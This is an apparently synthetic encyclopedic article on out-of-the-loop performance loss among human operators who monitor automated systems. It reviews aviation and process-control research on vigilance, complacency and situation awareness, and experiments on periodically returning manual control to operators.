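# Out-of-the-loop performance loss and the periodic return of control to operators

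## What happens to an operator who only monitors

Out-of-the-loop performance loss is the decline in people's ability to notice failures and resume control after they have been monitoring an automated task (watching it for failures) instead of doing it. The loss matters wherever a machine does the routine work and a person stays on hand to deal with exceptions, as in airliners, chemical plants and partly automated cars. One proposed remedy is the periodic return of control, in which the operator takes the task back at intervals for a limited time before automation resumes. The time the operator spends doing the task by hand is called a manual period, and any improvement in monitoring that lasts after it ends is called a recovery effect.

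### From flying the aircraft to supervising it

A pilot steering an airliner by hand reads the heading constantly, because every control movement depends on it, and so notices an error within seconds. When the pilot engages the autopilot, the steering becomes steadier and the work lighter. The instruments still show the same information, but the pilot no longer needs it to steer. The pilot now has to check that the autopilot is following the intended route and be ready for a takeover, in which the operator resumes control either by plan or because something has failed.

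*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) distinguishes three positions a person can hold in relation to a machine. Someone in direct control is in the loop. Someone with no control or no feedback, such as a person asleep when a timer starts their coffee maker, is out of the loop. A supervising pilot is on the loop, with no direct control but a duty to step in if the automation fails, and Barshi calls this the tricky position. Most research also describes supervisors as "out of the loop", and the term "out-of-the-loop performance loss" follows that looser usage.

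Supervision can go wrong even when the equipment works. In 1983 the autopilot of Korean Air Lines flight 007 stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass heading, instead of changing to navigation mode, which follows the programmed route. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace and a Soviet fighter shot it down. Barshi thinks the disaster probably happened partly because the crew did not recognise which mode the autopilot was in.

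The degree of automation is how much of the information gathering, deciding and acting the machine does, and it determines how much is left for the pilot to do. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a ten-level scale by the cockpit designer J. McDaniel. At one level, the automation displays a pending action and waits for the pilot's consent. Three levels higher, it carries out a series of operations that the pilot can watch but cannot change.

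McDaniel also estimated that a fighter pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene in about one second, while a pilot busy with something else needs several. The busy pilot must notice the malfunction, identify it, decide what to do and refresh his awareness of the situation. Some aircraft would not survive the delay, so a prudent pilot keeps watching, and the automation does not free his attention as intended.

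### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London that draws mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. More than three decades later, in a retrospective that reuses the title, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper and judged the problems it describes still unresolved.

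Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and two general duties, which are to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Operators who only monitor lose the practice they need to take over. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a plant's output smoothly with few control actions, while novices made it oscillate around the target. Skills such as judging the size and timing of an input deteriorate with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged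 input. Knowledge, too, becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator still has to handle the hard cases. When a takeover becomes necessary, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual, but has neither. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who control a process by hand keep predictions and decisions about it in their heads, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has to act at once can't do this.

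Between these rare events the operator has to watch, which people do badly. Citing vigilance research that goes back to 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms must then monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time.

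Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. The claim about skill rests on observed differences between novices and veterans, and on the reasonable assumption that veterans who stop practising become like novices. She states the half-hour limit too absolutely. In the flight simulations collected for the US Navy in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (1993), people missed many more failures when monitoring an automated task than when doing it by hand, but they still caught some well past the half-hour.

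To maintain manual skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that suggestion was "laughable". She advised against another popular fix, artificially raising the rate of computer failures to give operators more to detect, because they would stop trusting the system.

### Attention, situation awareness and skill

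Manual skill degradation, vigilance decrements and loss of situation awareness develop over different timescales, and a manual period of about ten minutes is not equally likely to counter each. Writers on automation tend to list these harms together, as one paper in Morrison's collection does in a single sentence.

Operators' attention declines within minutes. Part of the decline is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect rare events less often the longer they watch. Another part is complacency, checking an automated task less often than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. A pilot using the autopilot may check the heading less often because watching it is dull, or because there is a radio call to answer and the autopilot has been right all day. Complacency seems to explain much of the decline in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found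 that detection was very efficient when monitoring was people's only task, which is hard to explain if dullness alone causes the decline. In the Navy simulations, where people also had tasks to do by hand, the decline was apparent after about 20 minutes under automation.

Earlier experiments comparing watching with doing gave mixed results. Parasuraman and Bahri's review for the Navy describes one by Wickens and Kessel (1981), in which people had to detect a sudden change in how a tracking control behaved. Those who were steering detected it faster than those who only watched, which the experimenters attributed to the better feel for the system that comes through the eyes and hands. Idaszak (1989) also found that active operators of a simulated process noticed alarms sooner, but the passive group had to answer questions about a nature video at the same time. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) got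 the opposite result with a task of sorting customers into queues: people caught more errors when they believed a computer was doing the sorting. The "computer" was actually a replay of each person's own earlier session, so people may have recognised the difficult cases. From this, Parasuraman and colleagues concluded in their review that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking tasks. It also appeared in the later Navy simulations, when people monitored engine gauges.

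Of the things an operator loses by only monitoring, attention is the one a short manual period could most plausibly restore. Doing the task requires the operator to look at the right instruments and act on them, and the habit of looking may last for a while after the manual period ends.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and an operator can lose it during a single flight. A pilot who has not steered for three hours may not know how the wind has changed, how much fuel a diversion would take or which mode the autopilot is in. The experimental evidence for this loss is weaker. Kibbe and Wilson (1989), also covered in the Navy review, ran three experiments with a simulated electronic warfare display and found no difference between manual and automated modes in how much people remembered from it. However, memory for a display measures awareness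 only indirectly, and a simulated scenario does not reproduce a whole flight.

A period of manual control can restore the operator's awareness of the returned task if it lasts long enough. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes suggests that two minutes would be too short in a slow, complex process. However, a pilot steering by hand learns little about the fuel system, and the awareness gained starts to go out of date as soon as the autopilot is back on. Displays that clearly show the automation's current state and next transition, which Barshi recommends, address this loss more directly, as does giving operators time to look around before they take over.

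Skill declines over months or years. Parasuraman and Bahri's review cites surveys from the 1980s in which pilots of highly automated aircraft said they often flew by hand because they feared losing their basic flying skills. One manual period cannot undo a year of disuse. Many manual periods might add up to useful practice, as Bainbridge hoped, but steering in calm cruise exercises only the easy part of flying. Simulator sessions can cover some of the rest, including emergencies. Regulators also set recency rules, which require a minimum amount of recent practice before a person may operate. The laboratory experiments on manual periods last a few hours at most, so evidence on pilots is needed to judge whether any of this keeps them proficient.

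### Where the idea of returning control came from

Engineers first proposed moving tasks back and forth between person and machine for a reason unrelated to keeping people alert. Rouse (1975), in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, weighed static against dynamic allocation of responsibility. A NASA-funded project at the University of Illinois then developed the idea for the cockpit. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, treated the pilot and the computer as two very different servers working on one queue. Malfunctions and control tasks arrive at random, and the designer must decide when to switch the computer on or off.

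Queueing theory supplied candidate rules. Under one of them, the server starts when more than M customers are waiting and stops when the number falls to a lower threshold, m. The gap between the thresholds makes sense because each switch carries a penalty. Chu and Rouse then ran an experiment, reported in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, with the computer as a back-up decision maker. They varied how often subsystem events arrived, how much the pilot had to steer and how available the computer's help was, aiming to improve the combined performance of pilot and computer.

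The US Navy took up the idea for tactical aircraft, whose pilots had more information than they could process in the time available. Its programme, Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, studied adaptive automation, which switches tasks between person and machine during operation according to a rule. The rule might respond to a mission event, the pilot's measured performance or a model of when performance usually declines. When Parasuraman and Bahri's team reviewed the field in 1990, they found hardly any experimental evidence that adaptive automation worked.

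The Navy's researchers soon asked what happens when an operator who has been monitoring for a long time gets the task back. They called the pattern long-cycle adaptive automation, in which a short manual stretch comes between two long automated ones. Morrison reports that this periodic return of control improved monitoring for a time afterwards. Its purpose differed from Rouse's, which was to share out work, and Bainbridge's, which was to preserve skill. The 1990 review acknowledged that the boredom reported in automated airliners might be less of a problem in military aircraft, except long-haul transports, so the Navy-funded findings may fit an airline cockpit better than a fighter.

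### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Most of these experiments use the same piece of software. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, built it at NASA's Langley Research Center as a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer, which people without pilot training can operate. It puts four tasks on one screen, each in its own window:

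- **System monitoring.** The operator watches two warning lights and four gauges. Each gauge has a pointer that wavers around the middle of a vertical scale. When a pointer shifts away from the middle, the operator presses the key for that gauge.
- **Tracking.** A target drifts about, and the operator uses a joystick to keep it inside a small rectangle at the centre of the window. This stands in for steering the aircraft.
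- **Resource management.** Two main fuel tanks drain continuously, typically at 800 units a minute. The operator turns eight pumps on and off to hold each tank at 2,500 units, and pumps sometimes fail.
- **Communications.** Messages arrive over headphones, and the operator must retune a radio when a message carries the aircraft's own call sign and ignore the others.

The software can also freeze the screen and prompt the operator to rate the workload on six scales. The battery is still in use, and Vogl (2024) describes a US Army version with the same four tasks.

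Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy rewrote the software for the Navy programme so that tracking, monitoring and fuel management could each run by hand or automatically (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992). The monitoring gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines. In manual mode, the operator has 10 seconds to respond to a malfunction before it corrects itself. In automated mode, the software detects the malfunction and normally waits 4 seconds before correcting it, so that the operator can see the automation working.

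An automation failure is a malfunction that the software does not correct, such as a pointer that leaves its normal range and is still there after 4 seconds. The operator should catch it. Experimenters script these failures, called seeded failures, in advance to see whether operators notice them. The automation's reliability is the percentage of malfunctions it identifies correctly. The operator's detection rate is the share of automation failures they notice and report in time.

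In the standard experiment on returning control, the operator does the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand throughout, while software handles the engine gauges. The experimenters divide the session into ten-minute blocks and calculate a detection rate for each. In a manual period, which lasts one block, the operator also takes over the gauges, so returning control adds to the operator's work. When Parasuraman and colleagues tested eight people on the revised battery, performance on each task fell as other tasks were added, most clearly in tracking and monitoring.

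The battery's designers for the Navy chose experimental control over realism, and a cockpit designer can learn much more from it about noticing a failure than about dealing with one. In manual mode, an operator who spots a bad engine gauge clears the fault by pressing a single key, whereas a pilot who spots the wrong autopilot mode still has to work out where the aircraft is and fly it back to the route.

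## Finding out how well the crew monitors and takes over

Before handing a task back to a crew at intervals, a designer needs to know how much monitoring has worsened the crew's performance, if at all. The basic method is to introduce the same kinds of failure while people do the task by hand and while a machine does it for them, then compare how many failures they catch and how quickly.

In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) called the experiments comparing failure detection under manual and automated control sparse and contradictory. Their results differ partly because experimenters gave people different amounts of other work and planted different kinds of failure, so a detection rate means little without those details.

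### Detection rates under unbroken automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. A Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes the first experiment, which had 24 participants. Participants worked for four 30-minute sessions with the usual set-up, in which software handles the engine gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The software always caught 14 of them for some people and 9 for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only the pointer's position showed the fault.

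People whose software had constant reliability caught about 32% of the failures it missed. When people monitored the gauges by hand, they caught more than 75% of failures. People whose software alternated between high and low reliability did not differ significantly from the constant-reliability group in the first ten-minute block, but they caught more failures in every later block, and more than 80% after the fourth.

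The experimenters had predicted that constancy would matter, reasoning that people form a fixed view of a device early on and stop questioning it if it always behaves the same way. They were more surprised that the level of reliability made no difference. People neglected software that missed seven faults in sixteen as much as software that missed two. Designers should not rely on this result, because Gawron cites another experiment from the same laboratory in which people caught fewer failures as the automation became more reliable.

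For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off, so people had to find all sixteen faults in each block themselves. The constant group's monitoring improved but still did not match the alternating group's.

Two features of the design probably widened the gap in fault detection between supervising the software and checking the gauges by hand. The experimenters told people to concentrate on steering and fuel because software was handling the gauges, but also said it was not fully reliable and needed supervision. People checking the gauges by hand had sixteen faults to find in each block, while those supervising the software had two or seven, and rare signals are easier to miss. Neither feature explains the whole result. The alternating group had the same instructions and did far better, with no loss in steering or fuel management, and people with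 seven faults to find did no better than people with two.

Pilots also detect fewer malfunctions under automation, though the drop is apparently smaller than for non-pilots. One study compared eight pilots with twelve non-pilots on the same kind of simulation, and the pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% under automation. Gawron reports that non-pilots in the laboratory's experiments went from 70% to under 40%. Eight pilots are too few to establish the size of the difference, and they were monitoring unfamiliar gauges on a desktop computer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

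All these people saw the automation fail every few minutes, whereas an airline crew may go years without a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that someone who has already seen the automation fail several times in a session has good reason to keep checking it. People also usually handle the first failure worse than later ones. A rate averaged over dozens of failures therefore probably overstates how well a crew would catch a single failure in service.

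Real failures can also be much easier or harder to see than a displaced pointer. Vreuls and colleagues (1968) had pilots fly simulated final approaches with three kinds of autopilot failure. The pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice the first kind and 7 seconds to notice the second. Beringer and Harris (1997) found a wider spread among 24 pilots, who first responded to a runaway roll within 5 seconds but took from 13 seconds to more than 4 minutes to recognise a slow drift in the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level. A designer who tests a crew only with dramatic failures will overestimate how well it monitors.

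### Watching compared with steering

Controlling a system by hand does not always make failures easier to detect. Gawron reports, however, that people who steered detected failures better than people who watched throughout Wickens and Kessel's five-year series of studies at the University of Illinois. To test whether this advantage came from the feel of the joystick, Wickens and Kessel compared a stick that resisted movement with one that moved freely. They expected detection to be worse with the free stick, but it was not.

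Wickens and Kessel found better support in a 1980 experiment that gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic impaired detection in people who were watching, but a second steering task did not. In people who were steering, it was the second steering task that impaired detection. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation moves the load from manual control to perception and thought without necessarily reducing it. Planning and calculation will therefore impair a crew's monitoring the most, even though automation is supposed to free the crew to do that work.

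Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the reverse with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulator in zero visibility. The experimenters automated the left-right steering, the up-down steering, both or neither, and planted failures in one or the other. Pilots noticed a failure faster when the autopilot was controlling the steering that failed. The only failures they missed were in steering they were doing by hand.

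To reconcile the two sets of results, Rouse (1981) suggested that doing the task helps operators detect a failure if it gives them cues that directly reveal the failure and they have enough spare capacity to use those cues. Otherwise, the extra work takes attention away from looking for failures. A simple steering task on a screen meets both conditions, while a blind landing in gusts may not meet the second. Rouse was explaining results after the fact, but the suggestion implies that a crew's manual baseline applies only to the workload at which it was measured. Designers therefore cannot use a baseline measured in calm cruise to judge monitoring on a difficult approach.

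### Attention drawn elsewhere

The experiments point to two separate causes of the loss. The first is that the operator's attention goes to other tasks. The contrast in the 1993 experiments between operators who were busy with other tasks and those who were not supports this. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found no loss when a computer helped people spot conflicts on a simulated air traffic display, in an experiment built around that one monitoring task.

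Incident reports from working crews support this. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a companion review (Gawron, 2019), describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley (1996) of 143 incidents from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which crews report their own mishaps. Failure to monitor was the most common error of awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines accident near Miami, in which a crew busy with a landing-gear light did not notice that the aircraft was descending. Such reports leave out lapses that crews never discovered.

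Individuals also differ in how well they monitor, so a crew average can hide one or two people who catch hardly anything. Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students a questionnaire designed to measure their potential for complacency, then had them monitor an automated task while steering and managing fuel. Those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring and also at steering, which they did by hand. Scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as missing signposts (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general, rather than people who trust machines too much.

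Attention can also wander when no other task competes for it. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), six men from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA guided a simulated drone around obstacles by hand on one day and watched software do it on another. They pressed a button to acknowledge each of the software's manoeuvres, so that the number of button presses was the same in both conditions. About every two minutes, a questionnaire asked where their attention had been when it appeared. In the first half of the 45-minute session, the median share of reports that counted as mind wandering was 40% in both conditions. In the second half, it stayed at 40% with manual control but rose to 80% with automation.

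The study had only six participants, and Gouraud and colleagues called it preliminary. The software made one error, so the study is weak evidence on whether people miss failures when their minds wander. It qualifies the finding that people with nothing else to do monitor efficiently. In the 1993 experiments, the automation missed faults every few minutes, which gave people a reason to keep looking. A crew with little else to do doesn't have that reason when its system almost never fails.

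Casner and Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a routine simulated flight in a highly automated cockpit. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, the pilots found long uninterrupted monitoring tiring. Interruptions relieved the monotony but caused lapses, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them. Designers therefore cannot assume that giving the crew something else to do will keep it alert.

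### Understanding lost by not acting

The second cause is that people understand a situation less well when they receive information passively than when they use it to decide and act. The operator may look at the right display and still not know what it means for the next decision.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept over the decisions strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, and they recommended intermediate levels of control, where the person still makes some of the decisions. The link between awareness and decision time is a correlation, but it fits the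 finding that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

Anyone using intermediate control has to specify which parts of the work the person keeps. Kaber and Endsley (1997) divide a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assign each part to the person, the computer or both. Their ten levels run from manual control to full automation. Under "decision support", for example, the person and the computer both generate options, the person chooses one and the computer carries it out. Under "supervisory control", both monitor and the computer does the rest.

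An experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) helps to separate the two causes. In it, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves leaked and sensors broke. One group handled faults with no help. A second received an automatic diagnosis, a third also received a list of steps to carry out, and a fourth had software that carried out the steps once the student approved them. Every aid improved performance and lowered workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. When the aid was removed, only the group with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. But students in all the aided groups tended to accept the software's diagnosis without checking it properly.

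So keeping operators actively involved in the task preserved their ability to take over, but not their monitoring. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, which Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid. Most of them had not checked the readings that would have shown the error, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnosis unchecked. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, some errors came from people who called up the contradictory readings but did not take them in. A designer who records only where the crew looks will count those people as good monitors.

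The evidence for intermediate control is mixed. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people resumed manual work more successfully after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. Users of the more automated aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that the time limit on the veto and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret.

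Tasks that require diagnosis seem to be the hardest to supervise. In another experiment in the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated steering, gauges or fuel for ten minutes at a time, then asked people to recall any small deviations they had seen. People reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in the gauges and 25% in fuel management. A gauge reading always means the same thing, but whether a fuel pump should be running depends on the tank levels and the other pumps. Morrison's guideline based on this finding is that people will monitor automated tasks poorly if the tasks depend on diagnosis or on what happened earlier. Each figure comes from only six people and measures what they remembered rather than what they noticed. Participants showed no lasting loss when they resumed the task by hand after ten minutes of automation, so measuring a crew's takeover requires a longer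 automated period.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which Wickens and his collaborators tested takeover after much longer experience of flawless automation. People used a simulated robotic arm, like those astronauts use, to move a load past obstacles by hand, by following a guidance line or by supervising an autopilot that followed the line for them. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation was perfect. On the seventh trial the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People using the autopilot had performed best while it was correct, but they performed worst when it was wrong. The guidance line alone had improved ordinary performance and did little harm when it was wrong.

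A crew's detection rate measures only part of what it has lost by being out of the loop. To measure understanding, experimenters stop the simulation, blank the displays and ask the operator for facts about the situation, such as the relative altitude of a particular aircraft. They can also time the operator's first correct decision after a takeover, which is closer to what matters in service.

### Whether professional operators show the same loss

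Most participants so far were students or volunteers, and researchers disagree about how well the findings apply to trained professionals. The broadest evidence for a general effect is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), which pooled 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation on the same task. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people lost situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. He acknowledges that the loss of awareness was statistically significant but weak, and that its correlation with poor performance during failures does not show that one caused the other.

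The 18 studies included hardly any real operators in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, and say that few such data existed when they collected the studies in 2013. But researchers had already studied professionals in realistic simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list nine studies of automation between 1997 and 2009, most of them in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning asked why design guidance relied on a model whose predictive value they thought questionable.

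*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a direct test of the model's predictions. Expert operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's control room, where a computerised procedure system helped them test the plant's pressure-relief system. Eight crews each worked under all four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open. The crews' handling of the fault did not differ significantly between conditions, and their scores on a measure of situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. However, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems when more of the work was automated.

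Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The automation did not fail. The fault was in a valve, and the procedure system went on working. A working aid could reasonably help a crew to manage a fault elsewhere in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
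- The operators' own reports of out-of-the-loop problems supported the model, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- Without a measure of routine performance, the study could not test the trade-off between routine and failure performance at all.

Endsley agrees with most of this but rejects the first objection, since many real accidents begin with a fault in something the automation depends on, such as a sensor. She adds that every scenario featured a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another. The awareness questions came at the end of each scenario, when the operators might already have worked out what had happened. She also thinks the checklist task was a poor way to test for a loss that depends on competing work, because the operators had nothing else to do.

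With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance only if the true difference is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' difference scores, which is a very large effect. The study therefore rules out a collapse in performance with that procedure system, but it cannot distinguish a moderate loss from none. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are informative and that they suspect the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. A confidence interval would show how large a difference the data allow, and the claim is hard to accept without one.

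In laboratory studies, experimenters usually make automation fail at random moments and for no visible reason, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Working operators learn when it fails, for example in icing or close to a sensor's limits, and can watch more closely then. They may therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest, at least for failures of a familiar kind.

Endsley also reviews 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron compiled, and classes 58% as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These cases show that the problem happens to experienced crews, but not how often it happens or whether more automation makes it more likely, because nobody has counted the flights on which a crew caught the failure.

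A few experiments fall between those on students and those on nuclear crews, and their results lean towards the lumberjack model. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for in-flight icing. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than with no aid when the aid was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. The aid that recommended an action did more harm than the one that only identified the icing. In an experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. When it first gave bad advice, sending one aircraft into the path of another, they resolved fewer conflicts than they did by hand. Performance dropped much less among those who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, and they knew more about the airspace, which suggests that poor understanding caused part of the drop. Metzger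 and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts. When the aid was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

This evidence makes a loss likely for professionals who supervise one automated task while busy with others, such as an airline crew on autopilot handling the radio and a change of route. It gives much less reason to expect one in a control-room crew that works through an automated checklist with nothing else to do. Nobody has measured the loss in professionals well enough to predict its size for a particular crew, so the designer has to measure it.

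The number of people a test needs depends heavily on the size of the performance loss. Each person can meet only one first failure, so the manual and automated conditions need separate groups. If people catch 75% of failures by hand and 32% under automation, about 18 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 70% and 55%, as they were for the eight pilots, each group needs about 160. A small airline or a single plant cannot find that many people, but it can give each person several failures and accept that the later ones will make its crews look more alert than they would be in service.

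## Deciding whether a manual period will restore monitoring

People catch more failures while doing a task by hand than while watching software do it, so a manual period helps while it lasts. That alone is a poor reason to hand a task back periodically, because the automation will be on for most of the flight. Periodic return is worthwhile only if the crew keeps catching more failures after the automation resumes. Researchers found this recovery effect in several small experiments in the 1990s, but it did not appear in two later experiments, from 2007 and 2013.

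### The Navy experiment, block by block

Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn ran the main experiment at the Catholic University of America with funding from the Navy and NASA, and described it in Morrison's 1993 collection. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the same design and result. The figures below come from the 1993 account.

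Eighteen people who were not pilots worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for three 30-minute sessions, which makes nine blocks of ten minutes. The set-up was the standard one, with software handling the engine gauges and sometimes missing a malfunction. The experimenters treated three groups differently:

- **Control group.** The gauges stayed automated for all nine blocks.
- **Model-based group.** Everyone got the gauges back for block 5, in the middle of the second session. The name refers to a general model of when monitoring becomes poor, so the rule ignores how any individual is doing.
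- **Performance-based group.** A participant got the gauges back in block 5 only if his or her own detection rate had fallen short of 57% up to then.

In blocks 1 to 4 the groups did not differ significantly, and they caught only about 35% of the failures on average. In block 5 the two groups with a manual period did much better than before, as expected when people do the task themselves. The software then took over the gauges again, after a warning. In block 6, with everyone monitoring again, the two groups that had done the task by hand caught about 60% of the failures and the control group about 30%. The gap narrowed over the remaining blocks.

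If the software missed seven faults in a block, as it did for some people in the earlier experiments on unbroken automation, then at those rates an operator would catch about four of them instead of two. The gain is also temporary. If a gap of 30 percentage points closes steadily over the next 40 minutes, it averages 15 points, and the designer has to weigh that against ten minutes of extra manual work.

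Three papers in Morrison's collection, written by the people who ran the programme, give slightly different accounts of the experiment. Parasuraman and his co-authors say that detection after the manual period averaged about 62%. Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman give 60% for block 6 and say that the advantage then shrank. A rate that starts at 60% and falls cannot average 62%, so either the 62% covers only the blocks soon after the manual period or the gap narrowed because the control group improved. Hilburn's paper also reports four sessions, while the others report three. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason to treat the 60% as a rough figure.

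The opening paper, by Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman, matters more because it turns the result into guidelines. They write that after the manual period, detection returned to about its level at the start of the experiment and then declined at essentially the same rate as before. They add that detection improved on all three tasks, and more on tasks that need diagnosis, like fuel management. But they cite the same technical report as Hilburn and colleagues, who describe an experiment that automated only the gauges. Unless that report contains a further experiment, Morrison and colleagues' guideline that suspending automation helps "regardless of the type of task being automated" goes beyond the evidence. The claim that a manual period restores monitoring to its level before automation began also goes beyond the evidence, because people checking these gauges by hand caught over 75% of the malfunctions,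 and 60% is well below that.

Both rules for returning the gauges gave about the same benefit. Morrison's contributors concluded that a designer could choose between them on other grounds, such as workload or pilots' preferences. The comparison may have been weaker than it looks, because the two groups probably had nearly identical treatment. The average detection rate before block 5 was 35%, far below the 57% criterion, so most people in the performance-based group probably got the gauges back anyway. People chosen for doing badly often appear to improve afterward, since some of them were merely having a bad stretch. This cannot explain the result, because the model-based group was not chosen by performance and improved as much.

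The control group carried on without a break, a change of task or a message about the gauges. The experiment therefore shows that ten minutes of manual work is better than no interruption, but it leaves open whether the manual work itself made the difference. Participants had instructions to concentrate on steering and fuel, at least in the earlier experiments with this set-up, so taking over the gauges may have made them think the gauges mattered too.

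The groups were also small, with six people in each if the eighteen were split evenly. A comparison of six people with six has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance only if the true difference is at least about 1.8 times the standard deviation between people, which is very large for psychology. Pooling the two adaptive groups lowers the required difference to about 1.5 standard deviations. Small studies that do reach significance tend to overstate the effect, because only a large observed difference can be significant in a small sample.

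### Pilots, and a second manual period

The same researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, using the model-based rule and a control group. The two groups performed alike before the manual period. Afterwards, the pilots who had handled the gauges in block 5 caught significantly more failures than the control group. Morrison's collection does not give the number of pilots in this version, but it is unlikely to be large, since the comparison of pilots with non-pilots under unbroken automation included eight pilots.

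Pilots have less to recover, because automation had lowered their detection by only about 15 points, compared with more than twice that for the non-pilots. If a manual period can only restore performance to the manual level, it can give a trained crew at most about half the benefit it gave the non-pilots. A designer who uses the non-pilots' 30-point gain in a case for an airline will probably promise too much.

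In a third version, non-pilots took over the gauges manually twice, in blocks 5 and 8, while a control group monitored the automation throughout. Detection improved after each manual period, and the rate over the blocks that followed the first return was significantly higher than in the four blocks before it. Parasuraman and his co-authors took this as a sign that repeated returns could sustain monitoring indefinitely. Two returns in a session of at most two hours are weak evidence for that. The significant comparison they report is also between earlier and later blocks, so practice may explain the improvement. The study does show that the benefit reappeared after the second manual period, which followed 20 minutes of automation.

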